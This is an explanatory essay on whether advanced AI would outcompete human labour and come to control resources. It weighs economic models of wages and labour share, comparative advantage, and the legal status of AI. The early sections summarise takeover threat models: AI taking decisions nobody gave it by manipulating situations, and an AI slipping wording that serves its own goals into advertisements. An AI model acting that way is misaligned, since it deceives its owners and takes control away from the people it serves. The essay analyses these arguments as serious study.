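# Would advanced AI outcompete humans at nearly all work and take control of resources?

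## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The thesis that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would outcompete humans contains two forecasts. The first is that AI systems, which are computer programs that do tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as writing software or reading a medical scan, will in time do nearly every paid task better and more cheaply than a person can. The second is that they will then come to control most of the world's resources, meaning its land, energy, factories and money. The second forecast doesn't follow from the first without further premises, though people who accept the first often think it does. Most of the serious disagreement is about those premises.

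Both forecasts concern systems more capable than today's, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses that term interchangeably with "transformative AI", which would let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. But the usual definition of AGI, as the paper gives it, covers only cognitive tasks, and a system could match people at all thinking and still be unable to lay bricks. The economic argument needs the broader meaning of AI that can do all or nearly all the work people can do.

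### The argument in steps

1. AI systems will be able to do nearly every economic task at least as well as people (the capability claim).
2. AI systems will do those tasks for less than it costs to employ a person (the cost claim).
3. Buyers and employers will therefore choose AI, and most income will go to AI systems or their owners, with little left for human workers (the income claim).
4. AI systems, and not people, will then decide how to use most resources (the control claim).

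Each step in the claim can be true while the next is false. For example, a pocket calculator does sums better than any human, but if it cost more to run than a clerk's wage, offices would keep the clerk. If it were nearly free, offices would use it for sums, but an accountant who also talks to clients and judges what to count could keep the job, and might even earn more because arithmetic no longer fills the day. If a better machine did the accountant's whole job, the fees would go to the firm that owns the machine, and the firm's partners would decide how to spend them, so the machine itself would control no resources.

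The calculator example comes from *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run consequences of AI. The list uses it as a counterexample to the idea that superior cognitive ability brings dominance. But a calculator does only one thing, while the control claim is about systems that would also do the managing, investing and planning by which people direct resources. The example therefore establishes that the four claims are separate, but leaves open whether they would remain separate with AGI.

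### Loss of control via inferiority

One version of the argument goes almost directly from capability to control. Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, called it "loss of control via inferiority" in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). It has four steps: (1) AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions; (2) most decisions therefore pass to AI systems; (3) if AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future; and (4) a future outside human control will probably be bad for humans. The last step is a judgment about outcomes and goes beyond the control claim. The first three don't involve wages, so rising or falling pay is weak evidence for or against this version.

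A fuller statement, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, restricts the second step to decisions "where competence matters", presumably because people would keep some choices for themselves even if AI would choose better. It also adds the step that AI systems will often be able to make decisions nobody gave them, because better judgment lets them manipulate the situation. The argument could also hold if AI were superior only in being cheaper or faster. Growiec and Prettner similarly distinguish decisions that people hand over from decisions that AI takes for itself. People hand decisions over because firms that insist on slow human judgment lose out to firms that don't. AI might take them because energy and raw materials help with almost any goal it could have.

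Grace and her co-authors give the main counterargument themselves. People already own software that far outperforms them at its task and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes, but owning it has not generally made them less powerful. For example, a driver chooses the destination and lets route-finding software choose the turns. They also compare AI systems to companies, which are more competent than any individual customer. Customers track which companies deserve trust and make them compete, and they might handle AI the same way.

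This reply is good where owners can judge the results, but weaker where they can't. AI Impacts compares people among advanced AI systems to a child monarch, who holds official power but is so much less competent than his advisors that he struggles to act in his own interest. The fuller statement quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire someone to run it. He can't tell from interviews and references which candidates have his interests at heart and which are merely good at interviews. The main question is therefore whether owners could still check the decisions AI makes on their behalf. The history of software can't settle this, because owners have nearly always remained better than the software at judging the work as a whole.

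### AI as property and AI as agent

All this assumes that the AI has an owner. Many disputes about the income and control claims arise because only one side makes that assumption.

AI that is property has an owner, who receives its earnings. The control claim is about AI as an agent, meaning AI that holds resources and uses them for its own ends. If all AI is property, machines could do all the world's work and human owners would still receive the income. The income claim would then be true, and workers without capital might be in serious trouble, but the control claim would need a separate argument.

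Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains why an AI system might gain so little from its competence under these conditions. A clever newcomer to an economy gains influence mainly by selling work for wages. AI systems would probably receive no wages, since nobody needs to pay them to motivate them, and the proceeds of their work would go to their owners. She allows for exceptions, such as a system that writes advertisements and slips in wording that also serves some goal of its own. She also thinks that AI systems might take power in the long run as they grow more capable, if nothing else about the situation changes. Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, separates the two forecasts in a similar way. He thought it relatively likely that wages would fall very far and that people would receive value mainly by owning some of the machines.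 He also considered the possibility that human values would stop being the main force shaping the future, but called it more speculative and easier to prevent by coordination.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, takes the opposite starting point. Standard economics, he observes, treats humans as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. He puts both on the same footing, as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply labor in return. In his simplified model

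Xₕ + Xₘ = Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

where Y is total output, Lₕ and Lₘ are human and machine labor, Aₕ and Aₘ are the productivity of each, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. Humans absorb Xₕ and machines absorb Xₘ. How output divides between the two is, for Korinek, the question of who commands resources. Machines could enlarge their part within the system of property rights, by being more productive or more patient than people, or outside it, by outwitting people or by force. None of this requires a machine to be conscious.

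The choice of frame changes what a fact is evidence for. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article on Korinek's work, reports that technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. Korinek counts this as resources absorbed by artificial agents, and treats the companies as the nearest thing to such agents so far. On the standard account, shareholders invested the money and expect a return. This spending supports the claim that AI would take control of resources only if the shareholders could no longer have decided otherwise. Korinek says in the article that humans have so far owned and controlled all resources.

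The word "agent" adds to the confusion. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, define AI agents as autonomous software that pursues goals on behalf of human principals, and they expect such software to send and receive money. Agents in this sense act for somebody else, as an estate agent does. The software therefore counts as property.

Under American law too, AI can manage assets but cannot own them, and courts have to attribute whatever it does to a person or a firm, as Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have gone further and passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also lists Tennessee, but The Regulatory Review reported that Tennessee's bill was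 still pending in June 2026. An Ohio bill would expressly bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

Argentina's government wants to move the other way, though perhaps less far than it first appeared. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would own and operate, with human shareholders optional, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial and political system, with no human to hold accountable. Milei replied that a legal person is easier to govern because authorities can fine it, dissolve it or seize its assets. But *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill still requires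 a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* points out that the company, not the software, would hold the assets. The governing party has since proposed amendments that would require responsible humans. The bill was still in committee in late September, when Pessarini collected experts' objections to it in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that a proposal in Delaware would let an AI agent sign contracts and own property through a legal entity, but only inside a supervised regulatory trial.

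Legal title and control can belong to different parties. An AI system that owns nothing can still manage a portfolio day to day. People can also legally own the AI economy without having any say in it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the example of a saver whose pension fund holds technology companies through a long chain of middlemen.

### The economic terms

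A reader of *AI rights for human safety* asked its authors whether sufficiently capable AI systems would soon own all property if the law let them own any. The authors answered that a key question is whether people can keep an absolute or a comparative advantage in producing some goods.

A producer has an **absolute advantage** if it can make more of something than another producer with the same resources. Say that in an hour an AI system can draft 20 contracts or read 100 scans, and a person can draft one contract or read one scan. The AI system has the absolute advantage in both. A producer has a **comparative advantage** if its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of its resources, is lower. To draft a contract, the AI system gives up reading five scans and the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in contracts. If the person drafts a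 contract instead of reading a scan, the AI system can draft one fewer and use the three minutes to read five more scans. Together they produce the same number of contracts and four more scans. Trade can therefore benefit both sides even when one of them is worse at everything. But nobody would pay the person more for that contract than the price of three minutes of compute, the computing resources on which AI systems run.

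The **labor share** is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. It can fall while wages rise. If national income rises from 100 to 300 and total pay rises from 60 to 90, the same workers earn 50 percent more, but the labor share falls from 60 percent to 30 percent. The income claim is about the labor share, so higher wages alone would not refute it.

One input is a **substitute** for another if it replaces it, and a **complement** if it makes the other more valuable. AI can be both to human labor. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expects AI to mainly complement human labor at first, when computers do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, so wages rise with computer productivity. Once computers do most jobs, substitution can dominate and wages can fall. In Growiec and Prettner's account, the switch comes when machines can do every essential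 task. Until then, some human task remains a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing without more of it. After that, people find work only if they cost no more than machines for the same work. If this is right, good wages in the first phase are weak evidence about wages in the second.

**Surplus** is the gain from a trade, measured as the most the buyer would have paid minus the cost of production. If a firm would pay up to $100 for work that costs an AI company $10 to produce, the surplus is $90. At a price of $30, the AI company gets $20 of the surplus and the firm gets $70.

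The main economic objection to the income claim is that production also needs inputs that other people own, such as land, energy, materials and equipment. Even a monopolist selling all the world's AI could charge customers no more than the AI adds to what they could make without it, and would probably have to leave them part of that gain. On this view, most of the value would stay with the buyers and the owners of the other inputs.

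### What kinds of evidence there are

No single kind of evidence covers all four claims. Economic models are the only way to reason with any precision about an economy that doesn't exist yet, but their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, assume that energy will not hold back growth and that an AI takeover of decision-making would be irreversible. Someone who doubts either assumption can learn from the model what would follow if it were true, but gets no new reason to believe it.

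Tests measure how well an AI system does a set of tasks. The scores bear on the capability claim for tasks of that kind, and the test also bears on the cost claim if the tester records what the work cost. A high score doesn't show that anyone would buy the work. Market data (wages, employment, revenues) show what firms and households actually pay for, from current systems at current prices. These data bear most directly on the income claim, and they can lag well behind ability while firms work out what to do with a new tool.

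Surveys measure opinion. AI Impacts reports that in groups such as AI researchers and forecasters, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar loss of power is often between 0.4 and 5 percent. It also notes the objection that most of these groups haven't shown skill at forecasting, and that none, as far as it knows, has shown skill at predicting speculative events more than five years ahead.

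## Economic models of an economy where AI can do all work

Economists who model AGI mostly assume it can do nearly all work and ask what would happen to output, wages and labor's share of income. In some models labor's share falls to zero, while in others it rises even though machines take over most tasks. The mathematics is similar in both cases, and the difference depends mostly on whether there remains some essential task that machines can't do.

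### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives the income claim from two assumptions about technology. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which people or computers might do. For each task

X = L + Q/α

where X is how much of the task gets done, L is the human labor that goes into it, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If α is 10 for drafting contracts, then ten units of compute draft as much as one worker. If α is infinite, no amount of compute can do the job. Total output depends on all the X's together. Restrepo leaves the form of that dependence almost entirely open, except that he assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

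The two assumptions are:

1. For every task, α eventually settles at some finite number. This is Restrepo's definition of AGI.
2. Total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

The first assumption covers physical work, because Restrepo lets computers control machines and counts the energy they use as part of Q. It also covers work such as therapy, where he argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. The assumption makes only the capability claim, and whether the cost claim holds for a given task must be derived from the model.

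Restrepo divides tasks into two kinds. A task is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of the task grows too or its price rises without limit. His candidates include energy production, logistics, science and national security. A task is supplementary if the economy can grow forever while the amount and price of the task both stay bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

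If people kept one bottleneck task to themselves, growing compute would expand everything else while the human task stayed the same size. The task's price would rise until a unit of compute could earn more there than anywhere else. Since α is finite, the owners of compute would then move some of it to that task. The same happens in every bottleneck, so only supplementary tasks can remain entirely human, though people may keep working alongside machines in the bottlenecks.

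Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, even though the theory seems to call for AI to do some tasks and people the others. The textbook version requires only one of two trading partners to specialize. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

Once compute is at work in every bottleneck, there is a simple way to value a worker. Someone who does one unit of a task frees α units of compute for use elsewhere, so hiring that person is as good as buying α units of compute. People do best in whichever of their tasks frees the most, and Restrepo calls that amount their compute-equivalent units, or CEU. If every task is a bottleneck, total output becomes

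Y = A × (Q + the sum of CEU × H over all skills)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the number of people with each skill, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Labor and compute simply add up. Before AGI they could multiply each other's value, so that better machines made workers more productive. Afterwards another data center does nothing for a worker's productivity.

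In a competitive market the wage is then A × CEU, which is positive but doesn't grow with the economy. This ceiling also applies to workers in supplementary tasks, because firms would replace them if their pay rose above the cost of the compute that could do their work.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, replacing each one would take 10 units of compute, and each unit of compute produces $1 of output. Together the workers produce as much as 1,000 units of compute. If machines supply another 1,000 units, output is $2,000, each worker earns $10, and labor's share of output is 50 percent. If machines supply 99,000 units, output is $100,000 and each worker still earns $10, but labor's share is 1 percent.

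Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. A group of workers could always withdraw and produce things the old way, so if the economy is efficient, their work within it must add at least as much value as they would produce on their own. The argument works only if labor and compute are the only scarce resources. People who withdrew would still need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AGI economy for them, so wages could fall, possibly below the cost of living. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, also point out that he starts from an economy with no automation at all. Today's economy is already partly automated, and it is much less certain that today's workers would gain from automating the rest.

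Wages do better if AI also does science. Restrepo adds a technology level that multiplies all output and grows faster when more compute goes into research. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (his parameter β equal to 2), then in the long run technology grows by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent. In his equation, technology also multiplies people's contribution to output, so production workers' wages would grow by 10 percent a year too. The labor share would still go to zero because output would grow faster than wages.

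Given its assumptions, the model supports the claim about income. It does not support the claim that AI would take control of resources, because it treats compute as property. Restrepo discusses distributing the compute owners' income as a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land.

### How much compute it would take

In Restrepo's formula, the labor share can be at most the compute value of all human work divided by the sum of that value and machine compute. He roughly estimates that a human brain might perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second (in another passage he starts the range at 10¹⁵). At 10¹⁶, eight billion people would perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹.

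| Machine compute (operations a second) | Relative to all human brains | Highest possible labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (today) | 1/80,000 | nearly 100% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | equal | 50% |
| 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 9 times | 10% |
| 7.9 × 10²⁷ | 99 times | 1% |

Today's stock of compute is equivalent to only about 100,000 brains. It would have to grow 80,000-fold for the ceiling to fall to 50 percent, and another 99-fold for it to reach 1 percent. According to figures Restrepo cites, compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that rate, the ceiling would reach 50 percent in about 44 years and 1 percent in about 62. His figure for today implies faster growth since 2007, which would shorten these times to about 29 and 41 years.

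These dates shouldn't be taken very seriously. If a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, the stock of compute has to be 100 times larger at every step. The brain may also be a poor guide to α, the compute a program needs to do the job, which could be far less or far more than a brain uses. And the ceiling applies only after compute has entered every bottleneck task, which hasn't happened. Still, the model's results depend heavily on the assumption that compute grows without limit. There are not nearly enough computers today to replace everyone, unless programs can do human work with a small fraction of the operations a brain uses.

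Thompson and colleagues doubt that the growth will continue. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. The graphics chips that AI systems run on have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms for language models, however, were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. In Restrepo's terms, a better algorithm lowers α, which directly reduces the compute value of human work, so the labor share could fall even if no more chips were built.

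But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and if both sources of progress end, each further unit of compute will cost as much as the last. Firms might then stop adding compute while people were still cheaper at many tasks. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate, by a team that included Thompson, that people would remain cheaper for decades in many of the jobs that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This is an objection to the claim about cost, and it holds even if the claims about capability are true.

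### Weak links

The opposing mechanism is called weak links. If a product needs several things done and one of them stays scarce, having plenty of the others doesn't help much. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 chapter.

The simplest case has two equally important tasks, combined by what mathematicians call a harmonic mean:

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If X₁ and X₂ are both 1, output is 1, and each task receives half the income. If machines do the first task and people do the second, raising X₁ to 99 while X₂ stays at 1 increases output only to 1.98. Even if X₁ were infinite, output would be only 2. With X₁ at 99, workers receive 99 percent of the income, because nobody will pay much for more of something already abundant.

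The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, when one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use about 2 percent more of it relative to the other. The harmonic mean has a σ of 1/2. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. If σ is 1 or above, making even one task infinitely productive makes output infinite.

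Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula. If a set of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs, and machines become infinitely good at them while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

For the harmonic mean, with s and σ both at 1/2, this gives the doubling above. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 1/2. Jones and Tonetti also try a much larger change, in which AI does half of the work that people are now paid for, with infinite productivity. That half accounts for about a third of GDP. GDP rises by less than 20 percent with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, but more than triples with σ at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists have to estimate from past data.

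There is decent evidence that σ has been below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies, in which the average estimate for substitution between capital and labor is 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They also point out that the share of American private-sector income going to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

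It is less clear whether this carries over to AI. People have so far used computers for a limited range of tasks. Participants in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview noted that Nvidia's H100 AI chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips have since come out. If AI keeps creating new uses for compute, the price of compute may not fall as the price of ordinary computing did.

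### The same economy with two outcomes

One economy can fit both the weak-links model and Restrepo's, because his results hold for any production function with constant returns to scale, including the harmonic mean. Suppose such an economy has one unit of labor, and a unit of compute does as much work as a unit of labor on any task it can do.

| | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
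| 1 unit of compute, which does the first task | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 99 units of compute, which can do only the first task | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 99 units of compute, which can do both tasks | 50 | 0.50 | 1% |

In the second row, workers' pay has nearly quadrupled because they hold the only scarce input. In the third row, half of all resources go to each task, output is 25 times higher than in the second row, and pay is back to its original level. The only difference between these two rows is that α for the second task falls from infinity to 1. Economists on both sides could accept all three rows and still disagree about whether the second or the third describes the future.

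How wages move from one row to the next depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, Restrepo finds that the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout, though workers in particular tasks can be worse off for a while. If the limit is know-how, compute accumulates while some tasks remain impossible to automate. Workers who can do those tasks earn a premium, which disappears at once when somebody works out how to automate the last of them, as in the drop from 1.96 to 0.50.

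Jones and Tonetti fit a model to American data and simulate the future under different assumptions about which tasks can never be automated. The long-run division of income between capital and labor depends heavily on the last few tasks. If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, capital's share eventually goes to zero. If machines can do every task within finite time, it goes to 100 percent. In an intermediate case, people always have some tasks, but the fraction they do shrinks toward zero, and capital's share settles at around 36 percent, close to its historical level. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that fitting the model to past data doesn't show which case is right.

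Explosive growth also occurs in the full-automation case. Jones and Tonetti list Korinek and Suh (2024) among several works that raise this possibility when AI automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. In their own model, if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which can't be literally true but indicates runaway growth. If automation continues at its usual historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that the acceleration is delayed until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

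History offers some support for both sides. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in American private-sector productivity would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the old tasks, but the tasks people still did would have been weak links that limited the gains. The estimate also implies that the set of human-only tasks has been shrinking for 70 years, and that growth depended on this shrinkage. It is shaky, though, because Jones and Tonetti measured the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. If the true pace was half as fast, the gap they find between how quickly machines and workers improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

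### Tasks that might stay with people

Physical tasks are obvious candidates for work that will be hard to automate. Activities that are easy for people, such as walking or picking things up, tend to be hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

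Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds this into Restrepo's framework. In his example, output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and each always earns 50 percent of income (σ is exactly 1). An hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute to replicate as an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The labor share starts at 100 percent, stays at 50 percent for most of a century, and then falls to zero. The inputs are rough guesses, and the workforce is equivalent to only half a million people, so the dates are illustrative.

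The example shows that high automation costs only delay the fall of labor's share toward zero. In Bara's model, the share stays above zero permanently only if α is infinite for some essential physical task or if compute stops growing. Bara says his note relaxes an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo's α already varies by task. Bara instead drops the assumption that α is always finite. A permanently infinite α is hard to defend, since people do these tasks with finite brains and bodies. A delay of several decades is much more plausible, and it might matter more to people working now than the long-run limit.

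Checking AI's work may be another weak link. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of having AI do something is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Once AI can produce more than people can check, human verification limits how much of the output is worth having. The need for checking would keep people in work and in a position to notice when AI systems do something their owners didn't want.

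But firms can skip verification, unlike a task that is necessary and that nobody can automate. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip it, since the firm keeps the savings and others bear much of the risk. They also expect the supply of qualified checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and AI will be doing those. So verification protects wages only if customers, insurers or regulators insist on it.

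Thompson and colleagues raise the possibility that the scarce input is something other than labor. Restrepo's model assumes that doubling labor and compute is enough to double output, but factories also need materials, and a shortage of minerals such as rare earths could hold back growth however capable the machines are. This is a good objection to Restrepo's growth forecast, but it does little for workers, because if minerals become the scarce input, the income from that scarcity goes to mine owners. Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that people own land and minerals just as they own their labor. The point about ownership is true of people as a group, but many individuals own neither land nor minerals.

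### Paying for a person

However good the technology gets, α might be infinite for tasks that customers want a human to do, because even a machine that does the task perfectly doesn't supply what they want. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where machines could outperform any athlete but few people would pay to watch them.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks this applies to a large part of the economy. In *What will be scarce?*, he defines a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care and hospitality as well as art and craft. These fields employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He argues that as AI makes other goods cheap, people will have more money left over and will spend it in this sector.

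A similar shift happened in farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now employs fewer than 2 percent. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and spending moved to manufactured goods and then to services. Imas relies on a study in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than 75 percent of such shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices. Survey data are consistent with this. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

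Imas also has experimental evidence that people care who made a thing. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but that of an AI-made print by only 21 percent, apparently because buyers assumed that AI could always make more. According to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), Mandel and Imas also found that even slight AI involvement lowered bids a lot.

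That last result suggests that people strongly prefer human work, but also that they may value it less when AI does part of it. Imas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a doctor's job could stay in the relational sector even if AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. But if patients reacted as art buyers do, even a little AI would spoil the whole service for them. Patients probably react differently, but nobody knows by how much. Imas said that economists have hardly any data on how much more people would pay to keep a human in a given job.

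Restrepo considers the argument but is not persuaded. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system that matched the best therapists and knew its patient perfectly. Some people surely would, but in his model their preference may not matter much. He regards hospitality and live performance as supplementary, so humans could do this work forever without its price rising enough to keep up labor's share of income.

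The disagreement is about how fast spending on human services grows relative to total income. Suppose total income rises 100-fold and spending on human services rises tenfold. The people who provide those services together earn ten times as much, but their share of income falls to a tenth of what it was. Imas accepts that the labor share may fall, but claims that it won't approach zero and that employment will move into the relational sector. He limits the claim to rich countries, since poor countries that export commodities might lose their markets before they are rich enough to buy such services from each other.

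Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch, thinks the share could well approach zero. On the podcast he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting what people would buy once machines made everything. The economist might have reasoned that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible fraction of spending. A reply under Imas's essay, evidently by Trammell, applies this to the survey data. Rich households may well buy more human services than poor ones, but both choose from the goods that exist today. AI would speed up the invention of new goods, most of which might need no human labor.

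Trammell's argument seems stronger for the labor share, where Imas's evidence mostly compares people with different incomes at one point in time. It seems weaker for jobs, since people could still find work in a sector that makes up a tiny fraction of an enormous economy. Customers' taste for human involvement also can't affect some spending, such as when a company run by machines buys chips and power plants to build more machines.

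### Firms that mix people and AI

The models so far compare people and machines task by task. But most people work in organizations, and Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *Organizing Intelligence* that this can delay displacement and then make it sudden. They illustrate this with an economy of 14 people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the reverse scores. The other two score 1 at both but are good at helping colleagues work together.

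A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills. A coder alone scores 1.8, because bad writing lowers the score despite good coding. A coder and a writer together average 5 on each skill, so they score 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both tasks would beat every person in this economy individually but lose to a coder and a writer working together. Adding copies of the system would not raise its score, since they all have the same weaknesses. A test that compares AI with individual workers could therefore overstate how close AI is to replacing a team.

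The other ingredient is coordination. Human firms eventually stop benefiting from growth because people lose track of what their colleagues are doing, and in the example the best size is six or seven people. If AI systems coordinated well enough, this limit would disappear, and one giant firm could produce more cheaply than any number of small ones. Imas and colleagues think that current AI still coordinates poorly, and that this helps explain why systems with impressive scores have had little effect on employment.

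They then add AI that costs 1 unit per copy to run, and work out wages on the same scale:

| | Specialists' wage | Coordinators' wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Everyone stays employed in all three cases, but wages fall because firms can copy AI for the price of compute and human skill is no longer scarce. This is a version of Restrepo's wage ceiling. If AI then becomes good enough at coordination to remove the limit on firm size, a single AI firm takes over the large market. Specialists keep some work in a small niche market, and the human coordinators lose their jobs. Imas and colleagues don't offer these numbers as a forecast, and say they haven't worked out what happens to employment if AI improves much beyond that point.

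In the model, how fast people lose their jobs depends on whether they share a firm with AI. In one run, specialists do, and the firm gradually replaces them as AI gets better at coding and writing. In another, people work in all-human firms that compete with AI firms. All twelve specialists keep their jobs as AI gets better at coordination, until AI firms become slightly cheaper and the human firms all close at once. Both runs assume that workers can get 1 unit by doing something else. In the table they could get only 0.25, so the specialists there kept their jobs at 0.39.

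## Comparative advantage and whether human wages could cover the cost of living

In most of these models, people still have some work even when machines can do every task, but the pay might be very low. The economics blogger Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to today's.

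Smith's argument rests on comparative advantage. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one because his own time is limited, and Smith thinks compute will limit AI in the same way. Suppose some amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would give up $1,000. The economy does better if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built an interactive tool to illustrate the same point, though he acknowledged that comparative advantage alone wouldn't ensure that people flourish.

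### What the wage would be

Smith's example leaves out the doctor's pay, which is easier to work out in a simpler case. Suppose an hour of compute yields either 100 units of software or 10 units of care, and an hour of a person's work yields one unit of either. To produce a unit of care, the AI gives up 10 units of software and the person gives up only one. The person should therefore do the care, and the economy gains nine units of software for each unit of care the person supplies.

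But nobody will pay the person more for a unit of care than it costs to rent the tenth of an hour of compute that could provide it instead.

| Rent on an hour of compute | Highest hourly wage in care | Highest hourly wage in software | Pay for eight hours of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $40.00 |
| $10 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $8.00 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.80 |

The person's comparative advantage is the same in every row, and so is the gain from trade, measured in units of software. But if food and housing cost $30 a day, the person can live on the wage only in the first row. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but the gain can be far too small to live on. The cost claim is therefore true of care once the ceiling on the wage falls below the cost of keeping a person alive.

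This is a simple case of Restrepo's wage ceiling. If people can't supply all the care customers want, compute does some of it too, since in trade theory the two parties don't both have to specialize fully, and the wage equals the ceiling. If people can supply all of it, competition among carers can push the wage below the ceiling, at worst to what they could earn in software.

Smith suggests that in a very rich society people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But that willingness matters little if an AI offers an equally good appointment for $5, because a human doctor could then charge more only to patients who specifically want a human.

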